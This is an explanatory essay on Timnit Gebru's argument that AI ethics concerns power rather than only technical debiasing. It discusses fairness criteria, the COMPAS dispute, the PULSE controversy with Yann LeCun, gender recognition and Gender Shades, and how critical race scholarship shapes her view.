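# Timnit Gebru's argument that AI ethics concerns power, not technical debiasing

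## What is technical debiasing, and what does Gebru say it misses?

Timnit Gebru is an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who studies the harms of artificial intelligence. She co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020 and a year later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works outside the technology companies. In a June 2020 tutorial for one of the field's largest conferences, she told engineers that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", as VentureBeat reported. She said that fairness was also about society and that engineers could not shy away from that.

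Technical debiasing means reducing unequal treatment by changing a system's data, model or outputs without changing its purpose or ownership. Its two main tools are data sets and mathematics. Gebru has done such work herself, but she objects to stopping there.

### How the technical repairs work

Dataset rebalancing corrects for groups that appear too rarely in the training data. Developers fit a machine-learning model to examples by lowering its average error over all of them. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 training photographs show light-skinned faces and 50 show dark-skinned ones. A model that fails on every dark-skinned face can still get 95% of the photographs right, so correcting those failures does little to lower the average error. Developers can make the two groups count equally by collecting 900 more photographs of dark-skinned people or by giving each of the existing 50 nineteen times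 as much weight. Collecting is usually better because weighting adds no new faces. According to TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn't Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022), IBM and Microsoft updated their data after *Gender Shades*, an audit by Gebru and Joy Buolamwini that tested face-analysis software and reported the results separately for each group.

A fairness criterion is a mathematical condition that a system's outputs must meet across groups. Developers can build the condition into training, as a penalty for breaking it, or they can adjust the finished system, for instance by setting a different cut-off score for each group. Many criteria compare kinds of error. Take a tool that flags some defendants as likely to reoffend:

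- The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.
- The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of people who do reoffend whom the tool fails to flag.
- Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be right.

Now let the tool loose on two groups of 100 defendants each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
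| Flagged and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged, reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Precision | 30/50 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Miss rate | 20/50 = 40% | 8/20 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |

The tool treats the groups identically on two of the three measures. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in both. But a person in group A who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B.

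No careless design produced that gap. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, the three measures obey an identity:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

With precision at 60% and the miss rate at 40%, the last two factors multiply to 0.4 in both groups. The first factor is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the false positive rates are 40% and 10%. Lowering group A's rate to 10% would require giving up one of the other equalities. For example, if the tool still caught 30 reoffenders in group A but wrongly flagged only 5 people, its precision there would rise to 30 in 35, about 86%, compared with 60% in group B.

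The general result came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scored American defendants' risk of reoffending for the courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants went on to do. According to TIME's summary, it found the program more likely to rate Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk, and white defendants who did reoffend as low risk. The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both could be right, because they used different criteria. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool with equal precision for both cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal miss rates. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved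 a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They showed that three conditions can all hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly: a score means the same risk in each group, reoffenders get the same average score in each group, and so do non-reoffenders.

So somebody has to choose which errors to equalise, and the theorem does not determine who. A defender of fairness research can readily accept this, since whoever chooses can use the theorem to see the trade-offs of each option. Gebru's own argument starts with the earlier questions of whether a tool should exist and who gets a say in that.

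### Four claims, taken separately

Her position combines four claims, and a reader may well accept some of them and not others.

One of Gebru's objections is that data is not the only source of harm. In *Race and Gender*, Gebru (2019) recounts how Israeli authorities arrested a Palestinian who had posted "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook's software had translated into Hebrew as "attack them". Poor coverage of Palestinian dialects may explain the mistranslation, but it does not explain the arrest. Gebru points to the heavier surveillance of Palestinians, the stereotype of Arabic speakers as terrorists, and the officers' trust in the software, which was so great that nobody read the original post first. She makes a related point about Google Photos, which labelled a Black couple as gorillas. By her account, the software mistook white people for whales just as often, so a count of errors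 by group would have shown no difference, though only the gorilla label repeats an old racist insult. The arrest supports her claim that data is not the only source of harm, but it is weaker support for a claim that data matters little, because a better translation would have prevented it.

She also holds that an accurate system can still be wrong to build. Her main example is automatic gender recognition, software that assigns a gender to a person from an image. The systems she describes return only "male" or "female", so adding more photographs cannot make them right about a non-binary person. For transgender people, the harms range from being misgendered to being outed in public. She finds few benefits to weigh against these harms. One of the most common uses is targeted advertising, and the retailer Urban Outfitters stopped tailoring its website to shoppers' perceived gender after many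 of them objected. In a lecture at Stanford University in May 2022, she compared the usual order of development to building a tank, selling it, and only then asking whether it could be used for farming. "Let's not build a tank in the first place," she said, according to Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022). Few people would deny that some accurate systems should not be built. The disagreement is over how many, and one example of software with weak benefits does not settle whether the argument applies to systems such as medical imaging.

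Her third claim concerns power, meaning the ability to decide what is built, whom it is used on, and whether it is changed or withdrawn. She argues that those who control a system decide whose interests it serves. Gebru supports this partly with questions, such as whether courts would use the same risk scores if people who had been wrongly accused, and given high bail because of a score, had had the most say in designing them. Such questions are suggestive but can't be tested by experiment. Her account of Amazon is more concrete. The company announced a joint grant with the US National Science Foundation for fairness research while it was selling facial-analysis software to police. Shortly before, its executives had published posts attacking an audit in which two Black women found bias in that software. Gebru calls this pattern "capture and neutralize", in which a company takes up the language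 of fairness and sidelines the people who raised the problem. She was a party to the dispute, since she and her Google colleague Margaret Mitchell had drafted a letter, eventually signed by 78 scientists, asking Amazon to stop the sales.

Later events only partly fit her claim. By June 2020, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had all agreed to halt or end sales of facial recognition to police. The companies still made the decision, as Gebru would expect, but outside measurement helped persuade them. VentureBeat gave a major role to the error rates that Gebru and Buolamwini had published.

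Gebru concludes that the remedy must include institutional change, but she does not reject technical work. In *Race and Gender*, she calls for a "holistic and multifaceted approach", in which standards bodies would determine what kinds of system may be used in which situations and people from varied backgrounds would build them. This conclusion depends mostly on the claim about control. Someone who agreed that data is not the only problem, and that some accurate systems should not exist, could ask a legislature to ban those systems and leave the rest of the industry as it is. The case for changing who owns, funds and oversees AI also depends on the premise that the present owners' interests will keep leading them to produce harmful systems faster than legislatures can ban them.

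### Where she has said it

The earliest item on record is an article Gebru wrote in 2015 but never published, shortly after a conference where she was one of only a few Black attendees. She wrote that she was very concerned about the future of AI, not because of rogue machines but because of the "homogeneous, one-dimensional group of men" who were advancing it. TIME, which printed the passage in 2022, also reports that ProPublica's COMPAS investigation influenced her. That investigation came out in 2016, so her worry about who builds AI predates the dispute over fairness criteria it set off.

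*Race and Gender*, a preprint in 2019 and a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* in 2020, is the fullest early statement of Gebru's argument. It still focuses mainly on who takes part in the field. Gebru notes that Stanford's new initiative on human-centred AI first listed 121 professors, none of them Black, and that at least seven of the nine organisers of a 2018 workshop on ethical and social issues in AI were white. But she also considers funding, and asks whether researchers would be working towards drones that identify "persons of interest" if health agencies funded most AI research instead of military bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

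Gebru and fellow researcher Remi Denton then gave a tutorial at the Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition conference of 14–19 June 2020. According to the outline in AIhub's *Tutorial on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in computer vision* (2020), Gebru opened by asking who benefits from computer vision and who is harmed by it, before the tutorial turned to data in the second part and research practice in the third. Within days, a public exchange between Gebru and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, brought the tutorial's message to people well beyond the conference.

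Six months later, Gebru no longer worked at Google. She had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, text-generating systems that Google was investing in heavily, and managers asked her to retract it or remove the Google authors' names. According to TIME, Gebru says she replied that she would remove the names only if the company explained its objections and who had raised them, and that otherwise she would resign after tying up loose ends with her team. On 2 December 2020, Google answered that it could not agree and was accepting her resignation with immediate effect, citing an email in which she had accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices". The two sides agree on much of this sequence, but Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Google also said the paper had overlooked the company's safeguards against bias and its progress on energy efficiency.

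When MIT Technology Review interviewed her twelve days later, it described her team as one of the most diverse in the AI industry, yet executives could order its research withdrawn. If her account is right, having a diverse team did not help much when others held the authority. This is one disputed case, but her proposals in that interview were noticeably more about institutions than those she had made the year before. She called for more independent research, outside oversight of technology companies, and legal protection for workers and whistleblowers. She did not think universities were the answer either. She said they shared the "same sort of very racist and sexist paradigm" and that people moved between them and industry all the time.

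Gebru launched DAIR, her attempt at a different kind of institution, on the first anniversary of her departure, with $3.7 million from philanthropies including the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations. Its stated mission, quoted by Communications of the ACM, is "independent, community-rooted AI research free from Big Tech's pervasive influence". "Community-rooted" is Gebru's term for research shaped and led by the people it is meant to serve. In the Stanford lecture she gave the example of Meron Estifanos, an advocate for refugees with no technical background in AI. At DAIR, Estifanos is a paid research fellow and is credited on the work, whereas researchers would typically extract what such a person knows and publish it under their own names. Another fellow, Raesetje Sefala, lives in South Africa and studies the geography of apartheid from satellite images. The Robert Wood Johnson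 Foundation, a health philanthropy, reports in *How a Black Woman is Making AI a Force for Equity* (2025) that later projects have dealt with wage theft and with the conditions of data workers in Germany, Kenya, Syria and Venezuela.

A fair objection is that a research institute funded by foundation grants also depends on its funders. It also cannot stop anyone else from building anything. Gebru seems to recognize this second limit, since she has also called for regulation. She told European lawmakers that the most important safeguard against unsafe AI would be "curbing the power of the companies who develop it".

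By 2022, concentrated power had become her main theme. She said at Stanford that work on AI ethics "needs to be about institutional and structural change", and she counted Stanford among the places that held too much power over a world with no say in how technology develops. Billy Perrigo, who profiled her for TIME that year, described her as pushing the field past the question of whether systems are biased and towards "who's building AI, who benefits from it, and who gets to decide" its future. Gebru and Denton returned to the tutorial's subject in a monograph, *Beyond Fairness in Computer Vision* (2024), which grants that the fairness lens is useful for "a narrow segment of the harms".

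Gebru emphasised funding and ownership even more in 2026. Asked what American science needs to change, she told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, an interview for *Scientific American*, that incentives must be decoupled from corporations and the military and that "the funding needs to come from a different place". She offered as a model Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, which builds language tools on a small budget and runs them on its own computing cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon. In November she told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that she hears the industry's talk of superintelligence as a coded message about who should be in control. She and three others received the Right Livelihood Award, an international prize, in 2026, and Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) cites her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence".

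The change is one of emphasis. The DARPA question shows that she was thinking about funding before she left Google, and DAIR's choice of fellows shows that she still cares about who takes part in the work. She also still criticizes training data. In August 2026 she told Democracy Now! (*Deep Unlearning*, 2026) that the internet text on which AI systems train "represents hegemonic views" and that Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male". Throughout, she has refused to treat unfairness as a property of the data or the model alone, and has insisted that the people a system affects should shape it from the start.

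Some of her 2026 remarks are about how well AI works. In the *Scientific American* interview, she called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy", complaining of systems tested on their own training data and of poor documentation. In October, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she spoke of "faulty, unreliable systems" whose makers market them as all-knowing while lobbying to regulate themselves. Plenty of people in the field would dispute these judgments, but her argument about power does not depend on them. If an accurate system can be wrong to build, and its owners decide whose interests it serves, then a more capable system raises the same questions, perhaps more sharply.

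Gebru's own book, *Deep Unlearning: The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*, is due from Simon & Schuster in the United States on 16 February 2027 and from Verso in Britain on 2 March. She describes it as a memoir and manifesto "arguing for a technological future that serves our communities". An author page at Scientific American lists her forthcoming memoir and manifesto as *The View from Somewhere*, apparently an earlier title for the same book. That title inverts "the view from nowhere", a phrase she borrowed from feminist critics of science in *Race and Gender* to describe the belief that researchers can set aside who they are and where they stand.

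## Why would balanced data and equal error rates not be enough?

### Where the bias in PULSE came from

Gebru's tutorial reached people beyond its conference through an exchange that began with PULSE, a program built by researchers at Duke University to turn a low-resolution picture of a face into a sharp one. On 20 June 2020, a Twitter user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man. VentureBeat reported that it also depicted Muhammad Ali as white and gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair.

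*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that searches the faces another model, StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that matches a blurred picture when shrunk. This does not recover the original face, because the blurred picture no longer holds the detail and many different sharp faces shrink to the same few pixels. PULSE could only offer the kinds of face that StyleGAN produces, and StyleGAN had learned from a collection of portraits on the photo-sharing site Flickr.

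LeCun's explanation was that machine-learning systems "are biased when data is biased". The system had been trained on portraits of mostly white people, he wrote, and would make everyone look African if trained on pictures from Senegal. Gebru answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The next day LeCun said he had never meant to. In a thread that Andrey Kurenkov reproduced for The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, LeCun listed five sources of bias: the data, the features a model uses, its architecture, its training objective, and the way people deploy it. He still held that data was the cause in this case. He also thought data was the main cause in modern systems generally, because they learn their own features instead of using ones engineers design by hand. Gebru ended the conversation after LeCun called for a less emotional discussion, a request many researchers found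 condescending.

The Duke team investigated the cause. Neither restarting the search from many random points nor changing the region it covered made a difference. PULSE found a matching face somewhat less often for Black people (79.2% of attempts) than for white people (83.4%), but the team judged such gaps too small to be the main cause. The remaining candidate was StyleGAN, and the team cites an analysis in which 72.6% of its generated faces were white and 10.1% were Black. This mostly supports LeCun, although a trained model's behaviour depends on its training method as well as its data.

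In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021), Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues ran PULSE with a generator trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats. It rebuilt 80% of the cats as dogs, but only 2% of the dogs as cats. When the proportions were swapped, it rebuilt 98% of the dogs as cats. These results seem to support LeCun's Senegal prediction, but the method also exaggerated the imbalance in its training data.

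Suppose there are four dogs for every cat, and a blurred picture is twice as likely to have come from any given cat as from any given dog. The odds are then 4 to 2 that the picture shows a dog. A program that always picks the more likely animal will draw a dog for every such picture. If it picks at random according to the odds, a third of these pictures will come out as cats. Jalal and colleagues recommend this method, called posterior sampling, which needs no new data.

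Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, retrained PULSE and four other methods on two sets of faces. One was more than 80% white, and the other was roughly balanced across seven racial categories. Their unfairness score is zero when a method is equally likely to preserve the race of a face from any category.

| Method | Mostly white data | Balanced data |
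|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| DDRM, which builds images by removing noise in steps | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Balanced data helped every method, and helped DDRM enormously. But on the same mostly white data, one method scored 0.70 and another 0.05. PULSE also kept a strong bias after rebalancing. From pictures too blurred to show any sign of race, it produced faces that a classifier almost always labelled Southeast Asian or Latino, and never white. The classifier is only about 71% accurate on this collection, but that can hardly explain such a lopsided result.

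LeCun was right that data mattered a great deal, but it wasn't the whole explanation for PULSE's results. The experiments are evidence that rebalancing the dataset isn't a complete remedy. They support Gebru less than they might seem to, because swapping one algorithm for another is also technical debiasing, so they don't show that the remedy must be social.

One of Jalal and colleagues' theorems comes closer to Gebru's concerns. Suppose a developer wants the program to keep faces in their original group equally often for every group. Turning a South Asian face into an East Asian one is a success if Asian people count as one group, but a failure if they count as two. Whenever the blurring makes the two hard to tell apart, no program can meet the criterion under both groupings. Someone therefore has to choose the groups, and Jalal and colleagues ask who has the power to do so.

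LeCun and Gebru were partly answering different questions. He was explaining why one program turned faces white, while she was talking about the harms of such systems in general. His list included deployment, so they were closer than the quarrel suggested. They disagreed mainly over what to do. LeCun thought the most efficient fix was to show a model every category equally often in training, and that bias was more a concern for engineers who deploy products than for researchers. Gebru wanted researchers to ask what a system was for, which balancing the data doesn't answer. Even with perfectly balanced data, PULSE would still generate a made-up face, and a detective who used it on security footage would be looking for somebody who might not exist.

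### Accurate gender recognition

In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues wrote that automatic gender recognition does harm "in both incorrect and correct classification". They also warned that audits could make an objectionable task look normal. The paper is partly self-criticism, because Gebru and her co-author Joy Buolamwini had earlier audited gender classifiers themselves.

The errors are large enough to matter by themselves. In *Fairness through Feedback*, Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025) reproduce results from a 2019 test of four commercial services, using photographs with gender hashtags. On average, the services correctly classified 98.3% of women and 97.6% of men, but only 87.3% of trans women and 70.5% of trans men. Raji and colleagues mention that such failures in facial analysis locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts, so they couldn't start work.

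But those are failures of accuracy, so they don't show that an accurate tool can do harm. A system that had every label anyone could want and made no mistakes could still out people or sort shoppers by gender. Both harms would get worse as the system improved, because the operator could rely on it more.

Quaresmini and Zanotti think the technology can be redesigned. They point out that people also misgender one another, but the person misgendered can correct the mistake, which the usual software doesn't allow. They propose treating the software's output as a guess that users can overrule. This is a serious answer to Gebru because it shifts some power to users without abandoning the tool. They also concede that no label will be right for people who reject gender categories altogether.

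The proposal works best where it is least needed, because people who can correct a guess could have been asked in the first place. A website could ask its users when they log in, for example, but somebody walking past a camera in a shop may never learn that a guess was made. Feedback therefore helps with some uses but not covert ones, where Gebru's objection is strongest. A defender could reply that this is a case for banning covert uses, and that a hospital might have a good reason to record gender. The hospital might have such a reason, but it could also ask the patient.

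### Equal error rates and unequal harm

Israeli authorities arrested a Palestinian man over a mistranslated "good morning" and released him after checking his original post. Gebru's account of the case implies that equal error rates for Arabic and French would not have made the errors equally dangerous. If software mistranslates a French greeting as a threat, the police are less likely to be monitoring the writer and less likely to believe the translation.

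She attributes the officers' trust in the software to a general tendency called automation bias. In an experiment at Georgia Tech, participants followed a robot along an obviously inconvenient route towards what seemed to be a burning building.

A rough formula puts these points together:

expected harm to a person = number of times the system is used on them × chance of an error each time × cost of an error

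Even when a system's error rates are equal, it can harm one group more than another if it is used on that group more often. Suppose two groups have 100,000 people each, and a face-recognition system wrongly matches someone in 2% of searches for either group. Police run 5,000 searches on the first group and 1,000 on the second. If every wrong match affects a different person, the system wrongly matches 100 people in the first group and 20 in the second, or 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 5,000. Members of the first group therefore face five times the risk, despite the equal error rates. To equalise the risks through accuracy alone, engineers would have to cut the first group's error rate to 0.4%.

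One objection is that the example consists entirely of measurements. An auditor could count wrong matches per resident instead of per search, and could measure the harm from each one, such as days in custody. Gebru's own evidence about unequal exposure is quantitative. She cites a national survey in which drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, California, while reports of drug use to the police were concentrated in mostly Black neighbourhoods. Kristian Lum and William Isaac found that PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, would send officers back to those neighbourhoods. Arrests there would then become new training data, and exposure would rise again.

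I think the example shows that equal error rates are not enough to establish that a system is fair, but it doesn't show that measurement is useless for judging fairness.

 

Even with a better measure, police would still decide how often to search each group. They could equalise the risk per resident by searching the second group 5,000 times as well, which would raise the total number of wrong matches from 120 to 200. Searching the first group less would also equalise the risk, but it would reduce harm. An outside auditor would need the search records too. When Gebru wrote in 2019, no American regulation required anyone to check the accuracy of police face recognition or specified when officers could use it.

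### Collecting more faces

Better measurement and better training both need data, which someone has to supply. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of annotations for about 970,000 faces in Flickr photographs. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) reported that existing collections were badly skewed, with light-skinned faces making up more than 80% of six of the eight they compared. They thought the main problem was "how the systems are trained". As a remedy, they described each face using ten coding schemes, including skin colour, symmetry, and the distances between facial features, so that researchers could measure how varied a collection was.

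That March, NBC News reported that the people in the pictures had not agreed to this use. *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (Price, 2019) summarised the findings for *Fortune*. IBM offered to remove a picture if the photographer or subject asked, but photographers had to email links to their images, and IBM had not published the usernames that would have helped them identify which images it held. According to *IBM Diversity in Faces*, a page on the website Exposing.ai, a photographer later led a class action against the company.

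IBM defended the project to reporters as research meant to make facial recognition fairer, and said it gave access only to verified researchers. HealthBlawg's *IBM’s Facial Recognition Database* (2019) objected to the word "scraped", since the photographs carried Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them. That addresses a complaint about copyright, but not the concerns of the people pictured, who had signed no licence. Some photographers felt misled as well. Jessamyn West, who found 15 of her images in the set, complained of "mission creep" in Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019).

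Raji and colleagues describe a conflict between privacy and representation. To make a dataset more representative, its makers look for faces from the groups it lacks, so repairing the data can compromise the privacy of the people the repair is supposed to help. Merler and colleagues had already written that a database of every face in the world would solve the problem of diversity but would be impractical and raise significant privacy concerns.

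None of this shows that collecting data must do harm. A company could ask people first, pay them, and let them withdraw. Gebru and her colleagues needed faces too, and used photographs of 80 celebrities for *Saving Face*. Consent would have resolved most of the complaints against IBM, but not the question of what the improved systems are for. Gebru and Denton note that surveillance drives much of the market for computer vision. A system that recognises people more reliably may be worse for those under surveillance. In *Computer vision*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, Gebru warned that some proposed fixes "could exacerbate the problem rather than mitigate it".

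### Amazon's fairness grant

Amazon executives attacked the audit on technical grounds shortly before the company announced its fairness grant. Matt Wood, an AI executive at its cloud-computing division, said in January 2019 that the auditors had tested an outdated version of Amazon's software. He also said they had tested facial analysis, which assigns labels such as gender, and that this could not show how well facial recognition matched a face to an identity. The National Science Foundation said Amazon would have no role in choosing which grant proposals to fund.

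Wood's distinction is valid, since a system can be poor at guessing gender and good at matching faces. The audited part of the product also improved. When Raji and colleagues tested Amazon's gender classifier in October 2019, its accuracy differed by at most half a percentage point between four groups defined by skin tone and gender. Amazon was still selling to police at the time. The case fits Gebru's argument well on this point, because Amazon had nearly closed the gap that the auditors measured and still decided who could buy the technology.

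Amazon's funding of fairness research is weaker evidence for "capture and neutralize". A company can fund such research because some of its staff believe in it, and grantees whom Amazon did not choose could criticise Amazon. Evidence of capture would need to show that researchers with company money avoid questions about the company's products. Gebru instead says that few people in the field ask whether a technology should exist, and that many publish on ethics in the abstract. That may be true, but researchers could have other reasons, such as what journals accept or what computer scientists know how to study.

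Several American legislative proposals would have made audit results a condition for approving facial recognition. Raji and colleagues cautioned against this, because a company could pass a narrow test and then present its product as safe for uses that nobody had examined.

### What Gebru and Denton propose

Gebru and Denton think the fairness lens helps with only a narrow segment of harms, so their 2024 monograph describes what else researchers could do. They still include technical fixes, such as removing hate speech from a captioning system's training data so that it is less likely to caption a picture with hateful language. They also refer readers to a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning.

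They recommend that individual researchers document their data and models and examine how their own position shapes the work. They also recommend measurement modelling, which means checking whether what a system measures really represents what its makers care about. A developer who did this for gender recognition would have to explain why jaw shape should reveal someone's gender.

Gebru and Denton want researchers to consider history and power before they build, and they favour small systems for specific tasks, shaped by the communities that will use them. One of their examples of work in the public interest is a mobile app that helps farmers monitor the health of their plants. DAIR also presents small systems as an alternative to "one giant model for everything". Small projects give communities more say, but they do not stop a large company from deploying its own system on the same people.

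In their monograph, Gebru and Denton discuss collective action, whistleblowing and the right to refuse to build something. One engineer's refusal may achieve little if the employer can hire someone else, which is a good reason to combine it with collective action. Gebru and Denton recognise that many readers will feel they have little power over harms to society as a whole.

They also call for funding from outside the military and multinational corporations. This is probably their hardest proposal to carry out, because much philanthropic money comes from technology fortunes. When Communications of the ACM asked Gebru about this, she said that most of DAIR's grants were unrestricted but she did not know how long they would last. She wants the institute to earn its own revenue so that it can afford to lose a funder.

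## What does the argument take from critical race scholarship?

Gebru and Denton's advice to consider history and power before building anything comes from outside computer science. Critical race scholarship is work in law, sociology and related fields that treats race as socially made and racism as built into institutions. Gebru took from it a way to find discrimination that averages hide and a reason to be wary of using racial categories as data. She combines these with a feminist criticism of scientific objectivity, though that criticism is in tension with her own best-known study.

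### The General Motors case

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term intersectionality for the idea that discrimination on several grounds at once can be missed when each ground is examined alone. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) starts from a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964. When it laid off workers by seniority during a recession, every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. The plaintiffs argued that the seniority system perpetuated the earlier exclusion.

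Judge Wangelin (1976), in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc*, ruled for the company without a trial. According to Crenshaw, he refused to let the Black women who sued combine race and sex in one claim. General Motors had hired women before 1964, though only white women, so he saw no sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate. He also dismissed the race claim and suggested joining it to another race case against the company. The women replied that theirs was not purely a race claim. He feared that protecting Black women as a class would open a "Pandora's box" of new groups formed by combining existing ones.

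In *Race and Gender*, Gebru instead says the judges reasoned that a company that hired both Black people and women could not be discriminating against Black women, even though the women were secretaries and the factory workers were men. Her version is easier to follow, but it omits the seniority rule, which would have supported her argument. The rule was the same for everyone, but it harmed Black women because of whom the company had hired earlier. A fairness criterion applied to people with unequal histories can cause harm in much the same way.

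There is some evidence that courts still struggled with such claims decades later. *Intersectionality and Title VII* (2015) cites a sample of summary judgment rulings in which employers won 96% of cases with multiple claims, compared with 73% of employment discrimination cases overall. The comparison is only suggestive, since cases with multiple claims may also be weaker for other reasons.

### Gender Shades

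In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) looked for the same blind spot in software that labels a face male or female. They called their test intersectional but did not cite Crenshaw. Gebru made the connection in her chapter, where she says that their reading on intersectionality and their own lives motivated the design.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked two existing collections of test photographs and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. So they built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. These countries elect many women, and their populations are towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. They counted types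 I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In April and May 2017, they tested gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| All women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
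| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |

The highest figure is 34.7%, though the preprint of Gebru's chapter gives 35.5%.

Crenshaw wrote that Black women sometimes experience discrimination that is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination", and the Face++ results fit that description. Among men, darker skin made no difference to its error rate, so an auditor who compared only darker and lighter men would have found no disparity. Among lighter-skinned people, being a woman added about five percentage points. If the two effects added up, Face++ would have misclassified about 6% of darker-skinned women, but it misclassified 34.5%. The same sum gives about 8% for Microsoft and 19% for IBM, also far below the real figures.

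The European portraits tended to be of higher quality than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the 437 South Africans separately, because their portraits were comparable in resolution to the European ones and their skin types varied most. The pattern held in this group, where all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women, 23.8% of whom it got wrong. But only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so a perfect score on that group means little.

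None of this establishes why the products failed. The companies had not disclosed their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could only suggest that darker skin might correlate with facial shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in that data. *Gender Shades* can't settle the argument between Gebru and LeCun about causes, though people often take it as proof of biased data.

*Gender Shades* also takes only part of what Crenshaw offered. She argued that exclusion could not be solved "simply by including Black women within an already established analytical structure". The paper takes more or less the approach she considered inadequate. It adds darker-skinned women to the usual test of accuracy and leaves aside consent and redress. In that 2018 paper, Gebru was asking companies to close the accuracy gaps, which is technical debiasing. Her later demand that engineers rethink what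 they build, and for whom, is closer to Crenshaw's position.

The judge's worry about combinations also applies to audits, where six yes-or-no characteristics would divide the parliamentarians into 64 groups of about 20 each. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a case Crenshaw describes, the court would not let a Black woman represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to prove discrimination from figures on Black women alone. There were so few that promoting just two of them would have produced the expected share of supervisors, and the court found that shortfall too small to support her case. Dividing people too finely can therefore hide discrimination, just as averaging can, so an auditor has to report results for broad groups as well as narrow ones.

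### Racial categories as data

Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type because racial labels were too unstable. Black Americans have many skin tones, and racial categories change between countries and over time. They acknowledged that the scale they used is skewed toward lighter skin. Three of its six types can describe people seen as white, so it divides the rest of the world rather coarsely.

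The sociologist Ruha Benjamin makes the broader claim that race is itself a kind of technology in *Race After Technology* (2019), which Gebru lists in her chapter's bibliography. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) quotes a passage in which Benjamin says people use race to "sort, organize, and design a social structure". Her phrase "the New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation, describes software that continues a racial hierarchy while appearing neutral. If she is right, a racial label in a database is less informative about the person than about how institutions have sorted people.

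Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) applied this to fairness criteria in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*. Gebru did not co-write the paper, but Denton taught the 2020 tutorial with her, and Alex Hanna worked on her team at Google and later at DAIR. The paper points out that a criterion such as equal false positive rates needs a racial label for every person, and that researchers rarely ask where the labels came from. Even in the COMPAS dispute, nobody seemed to know their origin. ProPublica had taken the labels from a Florida sheriff's records, and one of its reporters told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had assigned them.

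The measured gap between groups can depend on who assigns the labels. The risk tool described earlier wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 people in group A who did not reoffend and 8 of the 80 in group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. Suppose a clerk assigned the groups, and ten of the 20 wrongly flagged people in A would have put themselves in B. Using people's own labels instead, the false positive rates would be 10 in 40 and 18 in 90, and the gap would fall to 5 points without any change to the tool.

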